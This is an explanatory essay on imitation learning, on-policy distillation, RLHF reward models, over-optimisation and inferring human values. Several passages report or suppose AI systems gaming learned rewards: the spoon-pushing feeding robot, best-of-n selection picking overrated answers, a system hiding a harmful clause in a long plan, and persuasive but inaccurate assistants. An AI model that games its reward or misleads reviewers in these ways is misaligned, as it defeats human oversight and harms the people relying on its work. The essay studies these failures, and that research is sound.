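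In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a teacher model scores each token of a student model's answer. In one example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. These scores help find the source of a mistake, but the lab trains each token only on its own score, so the penalty for a bad step doesn't depend on how much damage it causes later. DAgger has the same limitation in the cliff road example, where a car that has already gone over the edge matches the expert perfectly.

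### Results and conditions

Thinking Machines Lab reproduces figures from the Qwen3 team, which compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from a similar small model already trained on a stronger model's answers. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Measure | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
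|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the computation, not counting the computation used to create the teacher. In the lab's own comparison with SFT, a model that scored 60% on AIME after SFT on 400,000 examples reached 70% after about 150 updates of on-policy distillation. The lab estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples and between 9 and 30 times as much computation to reach 70%, but it extrapolated this from a trend and did not run the longer training.

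*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking. The teacher must also be able to do something the student has not already learned, not just score higher.

The first condition relates to the example of the robot that could stack blocks only slowly. On-policy distillation minimises the same KL divergence that favoured constant failure in that example. If a teacher solves a problem in three confident lines and the student needs thirty cautious ones, the teacher may give low scores to the steps the student needs.

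The method has nevertheless spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it.

### Why the teacher is a model

No human could do the teacher's job of scoring every token. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's tests, the student practised on a single mathematics problem, and the teacher scored 5,120 attempts. If each attempt were 1,000 tokens long, a person spending five seconds on each token would need about 7,100 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* argues that correcting models by hand would be similarly impractical, because people would have to correct model-written continuations of every physics book, and of everything else, until the corrections were many times larger than the internet.

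Human demonstrations can still be the starting point. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores it token by token, and the student learns from the scores. One demonstration can therefore provide guidance on text that the expert never saw.

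In one test, a model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. In another test, a thinking model learned from medical answers that included no reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with self-distillation but fell to 23.5% with SFT, which also made its answers much shorter.

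Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the teacher's extra knowledge alone explained these gains. On a task that involved choosing software tools, they trained the student to copy the same well-informed teacher's answers instead of writing its own. This worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than the full method, so training on its own text did help the student.

The method needs about two and a half times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A model with 3 billion parameters did worse with the method than with SFT, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. This is a mild form of copying a better-informed expert, which lowered the student's score by more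 than half in the earlier mathematics experiment.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

On-policy distillation still asks the student to match another model. Reinforcement learning drops the expert altogether. The model writes several answers, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

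The *advantage* A(x, y) is how much better the answer y scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt x. If we fixed A at 1 and used answers written by an expert, this loss would be the SFT loss.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a simulated robot task. When both methods reached the same score on a new task, the model trained with SFT had lost much more of its earlier ability. This might be because a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, or because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers tested all four combinations of the two features on the science questions. Models trained on their own answers forgot little, with or without bad examples, while models trained on answers from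 other sources forgot a lot.

A small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits suggests why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The network had to answer an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd digit, so 2 and 8 were both correct answers to a picture of a 4. SFT trained the network to give the particular answers the researchers had picked, while reinforcement learning accepted any correct answer, so the network could keep the ones it already tended to give. The network forgot more of a separate task the further its answers on the new task moved from its original ones. When the researchers chose SFT labels as close as possible to the network's original answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

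Imitation doesn't have to erase what a model knows. The damage comes from demonstrations that are far from what the model would itself produce, as human demonstrations often will be. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own saved answers doesn't fully solve this. When Thinking Machines Lab tried it with Qwen3-32B, the model got worse at following instructions. The lab's explanation is that any finite batch of answers is slightly unrepresentative, so the first update changes the model a little, and the saved answers then no longer quite match what it would produce.

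### What imitation cannot supply

The largest advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can reward behaviour no expert has demonstrated. A reward for keeping the blocks standing would teach the slow robot to stack them slowly, even if every person did it in three seconds. Similarly, a language model rewarded for correct proofs can learn to check its work as often as it needs to, while a clone checks as often as the people it copies. The rewarded model can also learn what to avoid from its wrong answers, which good demonstrations don't include.

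Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides the later stages of training by their source of feedback. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form from examples, preference tuning teaches taste from a learned model of people's judgements, and a third stage scores answers with a program, such as a test that runs the model's code. The program's score is the most reliable of these, but it exists only for tasks that a program can check.

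Reinforcement learning is also slow, because a model usually gets one score for a whole answer and has to discover which steps mattered. Thinking Machines Lab compares it to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. The lab says the model searches for better strategies and finds them by luck, and that this search can't begin unless the model already succeeds sometimes. In one experiment, reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach a certain level in mathematics. A fresh copy of the original model then reached the same level in fewer than ten updates by copying the trained model's strategy through on-policy distillation.

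Developers therefore combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation gives a model its language, knowledge and enough skill to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning builds on that. Because today's strongest models are trained with both, their success on long tasks is weak evidence that imitation alone would have been enough. Even a small model that learns only by copying a stronger one may pick up strategies that the stronger model found through reinforcement learning and that no person demonstrated.

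## Copying human judgements

Reinforcement learning needs something to score a model's answers, and nobody can hand-write a program that scores a moral decision or a letter that breaks bad news. Developers therefore often use a reward model, which is trained to copy people's judgements instead of their actions.

Judgements are easier to copy than sequences of actions in one respect, because errors don't compound when someone else gives the model each case from the same pile. A wrong verdict doesn't affect which case comes next, so the horizon is one decision, and a model with a 1% error rate makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. This holds only while someone else chooses the cases and they remain similar to those in the training data.

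### Predicting people's verdicts

Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early attempt to copy human judgements. It learned from 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated, white American crowdworkers, such as that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8% of held-out examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without special training. With only 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,700 judgements, Delphi already reached 86.9%.

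Once Delphi was online, the public chose the questions, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million of them. Visitors soon found some that it handled badly. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but objected to spending $15 billion, and people easily prodded it into racist and sexist statements. Some visitors were looking for mistakes, so Delphi's held-out score was a poor guide to how well it would answer them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, questions whether any test could be a good guide, since it is unclear what a representative sample of moral situations would be.

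General-purpose models have since become good at predicting human judgements without special training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate behaviours were in particular places, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any participant. GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 96.0%. The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the people gave their own ratings. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them is a weaker check than it seems.

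Larger models match human judgements more closely, but the improvement with size is slow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers of 75 model configurations with people's answers to the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The distance between the models' answers and people's was proportional to model size raised to the power of −0.10. At that rate, halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large.

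Language models agree less with people's moral judgements when a case is unusual. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 moral scenarios and changed a few words in each. In one, a person closes the lift door on an elderly neighbour, and the new version replaces the neighbour with an elderly mosquito. On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.4 to 1.2, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.5 to −3.3. Over all the scenarios, the correlation between models and people fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.46 and 0.64. The four models tested were much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may well notice such changes. But testing the four models only on the original wording would not have revealed the problem.

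Models also match human judgements less well when people are divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum to compare the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The shares were close when people agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, they differed by about 34 percentage points for GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

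Developers more often need to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and these predictions are less accurate. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary model correctly predicted people's choices in 74% of coding comparisons and 88% of mathematical ones, while a public model did so in 57% and 71%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reached 65.7% accuracy on comparisons of research reports, where two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

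A good score on one kind of comparison may not carry over to another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested models mainly on picking the one correct answer out of four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.4%, compared with 84.1% for the best model. But *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the same model correctly predicted which of two options scientists preferred only 49% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

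### Turning judgements into a reward

The usual way to train a language model with a reward model, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), goes as follows.

1. Developers start with a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better. This is repeated for thousands of prompts.
3. The reward model, usually a second language model altered to output a single number, learns to predict these choices. The number is the answer's reward.
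4. The first model practises on new prompts by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its answers.

Step 3 has to turn choices between pairs into a score for each answer. It does so with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the answers to prompt x are y₁ and y₂, with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), then

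$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a judge prefers one option to another is 50% if their rewards are equal and 88% if the first option's reward is higher by 2. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as behavioural cloning, with the judge as the expert and a horizon of one decision.

In step 4, nobody outside the system chooses the cases any more. The reward model learned from pairs of ordinary answers, but it now has to judge whatever high-scoring answers the first model finds. *Best-of-n* sampling, a simpler way to use the scores, has the same effect without further training. The first model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

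### The best of a hundred

Suppose the reward model is right about 99% of candidate answers but wrongly gives the other 1% the top score. A user who takes one answer at random gets one of these errors 1% of the time. If the reward model chooses the best of 100, it picks an error whenever there is at least one among them, which happens with probability

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A model that copies human judgements with a 1% error rate is as likely to misjudge at least one of a hundred candidates as a behavioural clone with the same error rate is to make at least one mistake in a hundred decisions. The clone's errors accumulate over time, while the judgement model's errors accumulate over candidates, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours those the model has overrated.

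We can also work out how good the chosen answer is. We assume that the true quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the wrongly rated answers are of average quality.

| Candidates | Error chosen, if 1% are wrongly rated | Average true quality | Error chosen, if 0.1% are wrongly rated | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
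| 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 63% | 1.19 |

With an error rate of 1%, quality peaks at a little over 20 candidates and then falls, even though the chosen answer's score never goes down. A more accurate reward model moves the peak but doesn't remove it. If the wrongly rated answers were harmful instead of average, the fall would be steeper. Underrating a good answer matters much less, because another good answer is chosen instead.

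Not every kind of error in a reward model makes quality fall as answers are selected more strongly for high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. If the two vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average has a true quality about 2 points above average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but stronger selection always improves quality. Quality can fall only if some errors are larger or more common among the highest scores than this kind of noise allows.

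### Measured over-optimisation

To find out what happens in practice, Gao and colleagues needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the human judge. They called its scores the *gold* reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to score highly on a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

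The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called *over-optimisation*. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original, which measures how far optimisation has moved it. With constants α and β that depend on the reward model, the gain in gold reward was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

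The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and loses all of its gain by twice that distance. The second is lopsided and loses all of its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

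Some newer methods have the same problem, even though they train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula used for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained this way.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far one can optimise with a given number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the KL divergence from the original model is at most K, the improvement Δ over the original model satisfies

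$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about any other answer. No method can therefore do better than choosing the best compared answer, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

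The benefit of more labelled comparisons grows extremely slowly, roughly as √(log M) for M comparisons. Doubling the improvement available from 1,000 comparisons would require 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Optimising beyond about K = log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule fitted the results closely and did better than the alternatives Aouad and colleagues tried. The independence assumption is strong, since a real reward model learns about one answer from similar ones, but the close fit suggests that this changes the pattern less than one might expect. As in Gao and colleagues' work, though, the judge was a large model. Its labels are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, so real people might be harder to copy.

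### A reward for the wrong thing

Reward models can also learn cues that only correlate with what people value, just as a clone can learn to brake when a dashboard light comes on. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated it with three simulated robots. They generated the preferences from a known formula for the true reward, so they could compare the learned reward with the true one. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

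| Robot's task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot higher than the successful one, so the problem was the reward, not the robot's training.

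For example, the feeding robot's spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded attempts. Moving forward almost always brought the spoon closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward forward movement. Rewarding forward movement ranked the recorded attempts correctly, but the robot could raise its score further by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

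A clone that has learned the wrong cue fails when it happens to meet a case where the cue and the real cause don't occur together. An optimiser trained against the clone seeks out such cases because they score highest. For example, suppose a system that helps tenants write to a housing office is trained against a copy of the officer's judgement. If the copy has learned to look for doctors' letters instead of illness, the system will learn to attach a doctor's letter to everything it writes.

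Hiding information from the reward model lowered performance even more. When the reward model had no data on whether the food had stayed on the spoon, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without that data, so the failure came from hiding it from the reward model.

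Held-out accuracy poorly predicted which reward models would work. In tests with inconsistent preferences, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%. A developer choosing between reward models would need to optimise against each one and have somebody inspect the results.

### When verdicts change the next case

Even without optimisation, a copied judgement can encounter unfamiliar cases. If its verdicts decide what happens to people, they also affect which cases arrive later, so the horizon is longer than one step.

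Suppose the copy of the housing officer takes over, and in its first month 1% of the files contain a letter about an illness that has nothing to do with the arrears. The copy lets all these tenants stay. They tell their neighbours, and the share of such files doubles every month, reaching 64% after six months. The copy has not changed, and it would still score as well as before on the officer's old files. Its own decisions have created the cases it gets wrong, just as a car that drifts off its line creates the views it can't interpret. Reviewing the files later would help some people, but it would not undo an eviction, so recoverability matters here too.

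The judges can change as well. New officers might learn the job by reading files that the copy decided, and so pick up its habit of relying on letters. The copy would then agree closely with these officers in a test, even though both would differ from the original officer. New data from people can correct the copy only if their judgement is still independent of it.

### Asking the judges again

DAgger suggests a remedy for both kinds of shift. People judge a sample of the system's current outputs, the reward model retrains on the old and new judgements together, and the system optimises against the updated reward model before the cycle repeats.

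Labels on the outputs a system chooses reveal much more about what is wrong with the reward model than labels on random candidates. In the example with a 1% error rate, a person who checks 100 random candidates will find about one error. If the person instead checks 100 answers that each won a best-of-100 selection, about 63 will be errors. DAgger similarly collects its labels where the learner drives.

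Some evidence suggests that labels from the right kind of case help. On the scientists' comparisons, where the public reward model did no better than guessing, a model trained on biologists' own preferences reached 62% to 69% accuracy. People agreed with each other 61% of the time. This shows that new labels improve prediction, but not that the reward model would stay accurate when a system is optimised against it.

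Tien and colleagues tested that more directly. After an initial round of training, they repeated the following procedure 50 times. They sampled ten runs from the current robot, labelled every pair among them and every pairing with an older run, and trained both the reward model and the robot further. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed badly. This was a preliminary experiment with labels from a formula. Both networks also continued from their earlier, mistaken versions instead of starting afresh, which may have made the mistake harder to unlearn. Even so, the result suggests that adding correct labels on new behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct reward.

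### Cases nobody has a settled view about

The formula in that experiment gave a correct answer for every movement, however strange. DAgger likewise relies on an expert who always has a correct answer. A driver who finds the car half a metre off its line knows which way to steer, but a person judging a situation unlike any they have met may not know what to think, and may give an answer anyway.

When Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 scenarios, people's ratings were more spread out for the reworded version in 28 of the 30 pairs, and the average standard deviation rose from about 1.6 to 2.2. For example, people broadly agreed that it was wrong for a man to stop his wife from leaving home or seeing others (average rating −3.0, standard deviation 1.65). When the man instead stopped her from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, the average was about zero and the standard deviation was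 2.47.

The scale explains part of this, because many original scenarios were clearly good or bad and their ratings bunched near one end. We also can't tell from a wide spread whether each person was unsure or people held firm but different views. Either way, a reward model trained on these answers would learn an average near zero, and a system would treat that average as people's view.

Copying human judgements can go wrong in two ways. The first is that an answer exists but people can't find it. Suppose a system proposes a 2,000-page plan for reorganising a hospital, and one clause on page 1,400 would leave the emergency ward without a surgeon at night. Everyone would object if they noticed the clause, but a reviewer with only an hour to read the plan would probably approve it. Retraining on that approval would teach the reward model that such clauses are fine.

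People may also not have formed a view at all. Someone might agree that parents may choose their child's temperament when the question mentions severe anxiety, but disagree when it mentions obedience. Neither answer is a factual mistake. The label depends on the question's wording, so a system that writes the question can influence the label it will train on. Letting people answer "I don't know" would at least keep these guesses out of the data, but the system would still have to decide what to do.

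### Helping people to judge

One reply is to copy the judgements people would make with more time and help, instead of their first reactions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes this for tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate alone, with AI systems helping them evaluate the work of other AI systems. An assistant could search the hospital plan for clauses that affect emergency care and show the reviewer page 1,400, so that the reviewer could apply their values to a case they couldn't judge before.

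The philosopher John Rawls offered a method for questions on which people have no settled view, and Jiang and colleagues use it to explain Delphi's place in moral theory. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. He later added a second half, *reflective equilibrium*, in which general principles can also correct judgements about cases. Someone with conflicting reactions to choosing a child's temperament could look for a principle that explains their views on education and medicine, then see whether they still accept it when they apply it to temperament.

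There is indirect evidence that current models could help with this. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When given the same task, three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. In a comparison designed to favour the philosophers, points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. A person who read a model's list would probably find a consideration they had overlooked.

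The coverage figures are less impressive given that a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81%. Listing relevant points may be an easy task, or the AI judge that compared the lists may have been lenient. Deciding how much each point should count is harder. Zhu and Lazar's results show that models have something useful to contribute, but they didn't test whether people judge better after reading the lists.

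An assistant can also mislead people. If developers train it to give advice that people approve of, its advice may become persuasive faster than it becomes accurate. For factual matters such as the missing surgeon, someone can test the assistant by hiding known faults in plans and counting how many the reviewers find. This test doesn't work for questions with no agreed answer. The best substitute may be to have people judge the same questions with different, independently trained assistants and see whether their verdicts converge. If the verdicts depend mainly on which assistant people used, a reward model trained on them will be copying the assistant.

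## Inferring values from behaviour

Even if a machine predicted perfectly what people do and say, its predictions would not show what they value, because people often fail to act on their values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A perfect clone of the student would miss it too. A clone would also copy mistakes that people make through ignorance. In an example from *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017), someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a clone with the same information would make the same wasted trip.

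This is no problem if we only want a car that drives as well as a careful driver. But the student wants help doing better than before, by their own standards. To give that help, a machine has to treat finishing the paper as the aim and missing the deadline as a mistake, and the record of what the student did doesn't include those labels.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano isolates this difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table covers every situation, so distribution shift and compounding error disappear. The remaining task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considers even that wide open.

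### Four explanations of a smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, isn't enough to determine their values. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

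Steinhardt and Evans discuss Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. Suppose, for simplicity, that Bob only ever makes two choices. He takes salad instead of chips at lunch, and he smokes a cigarette afterwards. The table gives four explanations for these choices and, for each, the score that Bob's reward function gives to each option.

| Explanation | Salad | Chips | Cigarette | No cigarette | How Bob chooses |
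|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |
| Addicted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score, except when craving |

All four explanations predict that Bob will have a salad and a cigarette every day, but they imply different ways to help him. An assistant that believed he was rational would bring him both. If it believed he was anti-rational, it would take both away, and if it believed he had no preferences, nothing it did would matter. It would bring the salad and help him stop smoking only if it believed he was addicted.

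The same trick works for any person. Given a planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so somebody who pursues R and somebody who perversely works against −R behave identically. In fact, any reward function at all fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

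Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits several reward functions, but we can narrow them down by watching the person in more situations, for example by offering Bob £10 to skip a cigarette. This doesn't help if we don't know how rational Bob is. If he refuses the money, he may love smoking or be badly addicted.

The possible harm is large. Suppose an assistant must choose between two options for Bob, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. If it always picks the same option, Bob could end up as much as 2 worse off than with the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy has some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

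### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

1. A program that specifies a fitting planner and reward function can also produce the person's policy, with one more short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
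2. A program for the policy needs only a line or two more to become one of the strange explanations. To make Bob rational, for instance, we add "score 1 for whatever Bob does and 0 for anything else" and "take the highest score". The strange explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. An explanation that we would accept also has to specify which actions are mistakes, and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person would need a great many such details, so it would be longer than the strange explanations.

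Preferring simpler explanations therefore favours wrong answers over the right one. Even if we found the right planner and reward function, their opposites would be almost as simple, because they need only two extra minus signs.

The third step is an informal argument, because nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable explanation. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first. Measuring the program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the principle work either.

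Observing a person's brain activity as well as their behaviour might help us infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand, whose opponent is betting very confidently. She may call because she wants money and her cards will probably win, or because she wants to charm her opponent by losing to him and his confidence suggests he will win. If we could read her reasoning and see whether she was calculating odds or studying his face, we would know which motive she had. But we would first have to know what each signal in her brain meant.

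Any sensible designer would reject the idea that Bob was anti-rational, but that judgement has to come from the designer, because no amount of data would rule the idea out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements *normative assumptions*, and compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. People constantly work out what others want and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. The difficult cases are those where their assumptions differ, such as whether a contented smoker is making a mistake.

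### When the model of the human is wrong

Designers of programs that infer values from behaviour commonly assume that people are rational apart from random mistakes, and so choose better actions more often than worse ones. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the mistakes are systematic. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort, finishing brings a reward that the program has to infer, and finishing late in the period is very slightly worse than finishing early. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but Alice writes it on the ninth.

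After Alice puts off writing the paper for six days, a program that allows only for random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally writes it, the program attributes her behaviour mostly to random slips, and after nine days of data its estimate is about where it began. A second program also allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present. If work one day away feels half as unpleasant as the same work today, writing the paper tomorrow always looks better to her than writing it now, until the last day. This program never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

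The better model of Alice also fits her behaviour better, but that doesn't always happen. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys the task predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it might get two days wrong. A designer who compared held-out scores would therefore choose the first model, which is completely wrong about what the person wants. That model would predict that the person would carry on with the task even if a short cut to the goal appeared.

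Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong standard even in principle, because the most accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. Any improvement on the person's decisions has to come from the part of the model that identifies mistakes, which he calls "the main affair". He also doubts that people are rational agents with some errors added. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is built to maximise would be reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue on their behalf.

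No model of human behaviour is perfect, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. If it can, even a very good model of human psychology may not be good enough to infer values accurately. They work out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrank as the models improved. This suggests that improving our models of people is useful even if they remain imperfect.

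### People who avoid risk and remember the past

Muni, Derman and colleagues point out in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* (ICML workshop, 2025) that standard imitation learning assumes people maximise their average reward and make choices based only on the current state. Behavioural economists have found that people care about risk and take their past experience into account. Muni and colleagues show that standard methods can't reproduce every policy that is best for someone who cares about risk.

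An example shows how the two assumptions interact. A freelancer earns either nothing or £1,000 in the first half of each month, with equal probability. In the second half, she can work to earn £1,000 or rest. She works only if she has earned nothing, so she always ends the month with £1,000, exactly enough for the rent.

A clone that sees the date and the available work but not her earlier income learns to work half the time. Its average income is also £1,000, but it ends a quarter of months with nothing and another quarter with £2,000. Working more often wouldn't make it more like her. If the clone works with probability q, the chance that it ends the month with the wrong amount is

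$$\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12$$

whatever q is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that a gap of this size can occur in a task with only three steps.

The freelancer cares a great deal about paying the rent, but a program that tried to learn her values from her behaviour could miss this. If it assumed that she wanted the highest average income, it would infer that she was lazy. If it also ignored her past income, it would find that she worked in only half of apparently identical situations and infer that she hardly cared whether she worked.

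Lazzati and Metelli solve the copying problem by having the learner track the reward earned so far, and they prove that this is enough to reproduce the expert's whole range of outcomes. But their main methods assume that the learner already knows the reward function. In the freelancer example, the learner would need to know that the reward is money.

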